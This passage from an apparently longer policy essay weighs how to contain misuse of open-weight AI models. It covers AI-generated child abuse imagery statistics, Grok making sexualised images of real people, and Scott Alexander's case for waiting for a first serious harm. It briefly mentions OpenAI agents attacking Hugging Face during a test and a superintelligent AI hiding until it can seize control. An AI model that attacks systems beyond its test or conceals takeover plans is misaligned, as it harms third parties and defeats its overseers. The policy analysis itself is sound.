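Police and companies would lose much of this if the misuse took place on one person's computer.

| Means of containment | Where it worked | Against a model that someone runs privately |
|---|---|---|
| Seizing or hacking a suspect's device | EncroChat, Archetyp | Works once police have a suspect, but running the model alerts nobody |
| Pressure on companies in between | British site blocks, Telegram | Works before the download and when the user shares the result |
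| Following payments | Welcome to Video | Works only if the user buys or sells something |
| Infiltration | Hansa, ANOM | Works on groups, but not on someone acting alone |
| Legal substitutes | Music streaming | Works for people whose aim is lawful |

Hardware matters more for open-weight models than it did for Tor, which runs on any laptop. Someone misusing Kimi K3 would probably have to rent machines from a company that police can question, but an image generator can run on a gaming computer. As smaller models improve, people will be able to do more without a hosting company.

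Legal substitutes may also work better than they first appear to. A penetration tester who uses an unrestricted open model because a closed one refuses ordinary security questions would often be content with a closed model that answered after checking their credentials. Fewer innocent people would then depend on unrestricted models, though no legal service would satisfy someone who wants to make a weapon.

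Most misuse also harms people only when it reaches beyond the user's own computer. A fraudster must send the email, and a hacker must connect to the victim's network, so banks and network operators still have a chance to stop them. Private possession of abuse images is an exception, because an image can harm its victim even if its maker never shares it.

### Sexual imagery from open image models

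The British company Stability AI published the image model Stable Diffusion in August 2022. Anyone with a good graphics card could run it, and some people soon fine-tuned it to make pornography, including images of real people and of children. Stability AI removed most nude images from the training data for version 2 that November. Many users disliked the result and stayed with the older version, which the company couldn't recall.

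The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds child abuse imagery online and works to get it removed. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports that in 2025 its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-made images and videos as realistic child abuse. IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) reports that 3,440 of these were videos, up from 13 in 2024, and that the videos often showed real children whom analysts could recognise. Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that analysts counted 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, compared with just over 4,500 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate was about 2.8 times as high.

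These counts depend on where analysts look, and they miss images that stay on private computers. They also don't show which model made an image, so nobody can say how much of the rise comes from open weights. Closed models have caused similar harm. In January 2026 Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, made sexualised images of real women and some children for anyone who asked. Regulators in several countries intervened and X restricted the feature, which Stability AI could not do with the models it had released.

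Children also reported 420 sexual images of themselves that they said were fake to a British removal service in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) notes that AI may not have produced all of them. An IWF analyst quoted in Henrys's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse material reached record high in 2025* (2026) said survivors feel the making and sharing of such images as keenly as older forms of abuse.

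Authorities have mostly acted against people who offer the tools. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 "undressing" websites in 2024, and several went offline. In 2025 the model-sharing site Civitai banned AI models made to depict real people, under pressure from payment companies. Britain has made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to adapt a model to produce child abuse imagery or to distribute such a model. Since 2 December 2026 the European Union has banned AI systems for making child abuse imagery or intimate pictures of people without their consent.

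These measures should make the tools harder for a curious teenager to find, much as the site blocks did with pirated films, but they will do less to stop a determined offender who already has the files. The European ban is too recent to judge, but the British figures rose while governments were already acting. None of these governments banned open image models in general.

### Waiting for the first serious harm

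In August 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander argued against restricting open weights early. He worries about catastrophic AI and doubts that open weights can last, which makes his argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* more interesting than the usual defence. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Voters resent preparing for a disaster but demand strong action after one. He cites the attacks of 11 September 2001, Covid-19 and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's own agents carried out during a test.
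2. People who worry about AI should therefore spend their limited influence on early action only where waiting for a first, smaller disaster would be too late.
3. A superintelligent AI planning to take over would hide until it was ready, so that danger needs early action.
4. Criminal hacking does not. It may cost billions of dollars, but governments would step in long before the internet collapsed.
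5. Biological attacks by individuals and groups have mostly killed nobody. AI would make them twice as deadly before it made them a thousand times as deadly, and an attack that killed two people would be enough for governments to ban everything.
6. Fighting the supporters of open weights now would use up goodwill and still fail. They also have a point, because open weights may keep people from depending on a few companies, so they deserve the chance to prove the pessimists wrong.

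Alexander says the strongest counterargument is that biological attacks are rare and AI is improving fast, so there might be no attempt between the twofold and the thousandfold stage. Suppose attempts come at random, once every three years on average. The chance that none occurs in *t* years is then *e*^(−*t*/3). If the interval between the two stages lasts three years, there is a 37% chance of no warning, and if it lasts one year, 72%. Alexander also expects AI to make attempts more frequent. If it doubled their number, the chances would fall to 14% and 51%. These rates are invented, but his argument gets much weaker if progress is quick. He also relies on hacking to alarm governments first, which seems likely enough, though a ban on hacking tools wouldn't necessarily cover biology.

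Democracies never banned Tor despite years of child abuse on it, and AI-made abuse imagery has led to laws against particular uses. This casts doubt on Alexander's expectation that governments will panic. Voters react more to a sudden shock than to harm that builds up slowly among people they don't know. Criminals with open models might steadily increase fraud and break-ins without causing any single event that forces a decision.

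A late ban would also stop only future releases, since the model used in the first serious attack would remain on people's computers. Waiting is safe only if open models at the time of that attack are still far from the thousandfold stage. The lead of closed models gives governments time to test for each ability. But governments would have to act on a bad test result before an attack happened, and Alexander thinks they avoid acting that early.

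Misuse of Tor, BitTorrent and encrypted messengers caused harm in many separate cases, and the authorities could learn from the early ones. When the Dutch police took over Hansa, they knew from previous closures that customers would move to another market. Film companies learned from The Pirate Bay that blocking one site was useless. No single pirate or drug dealer could do enough damage to make those lessons too late. Fraud, sexual imagery and most hacking with open models are probably similar, although learning from early cases doesn't help their victims. A pandemic that someone started with a model's help would be different, because the first case could kill more people than all the misuse of Tor has.
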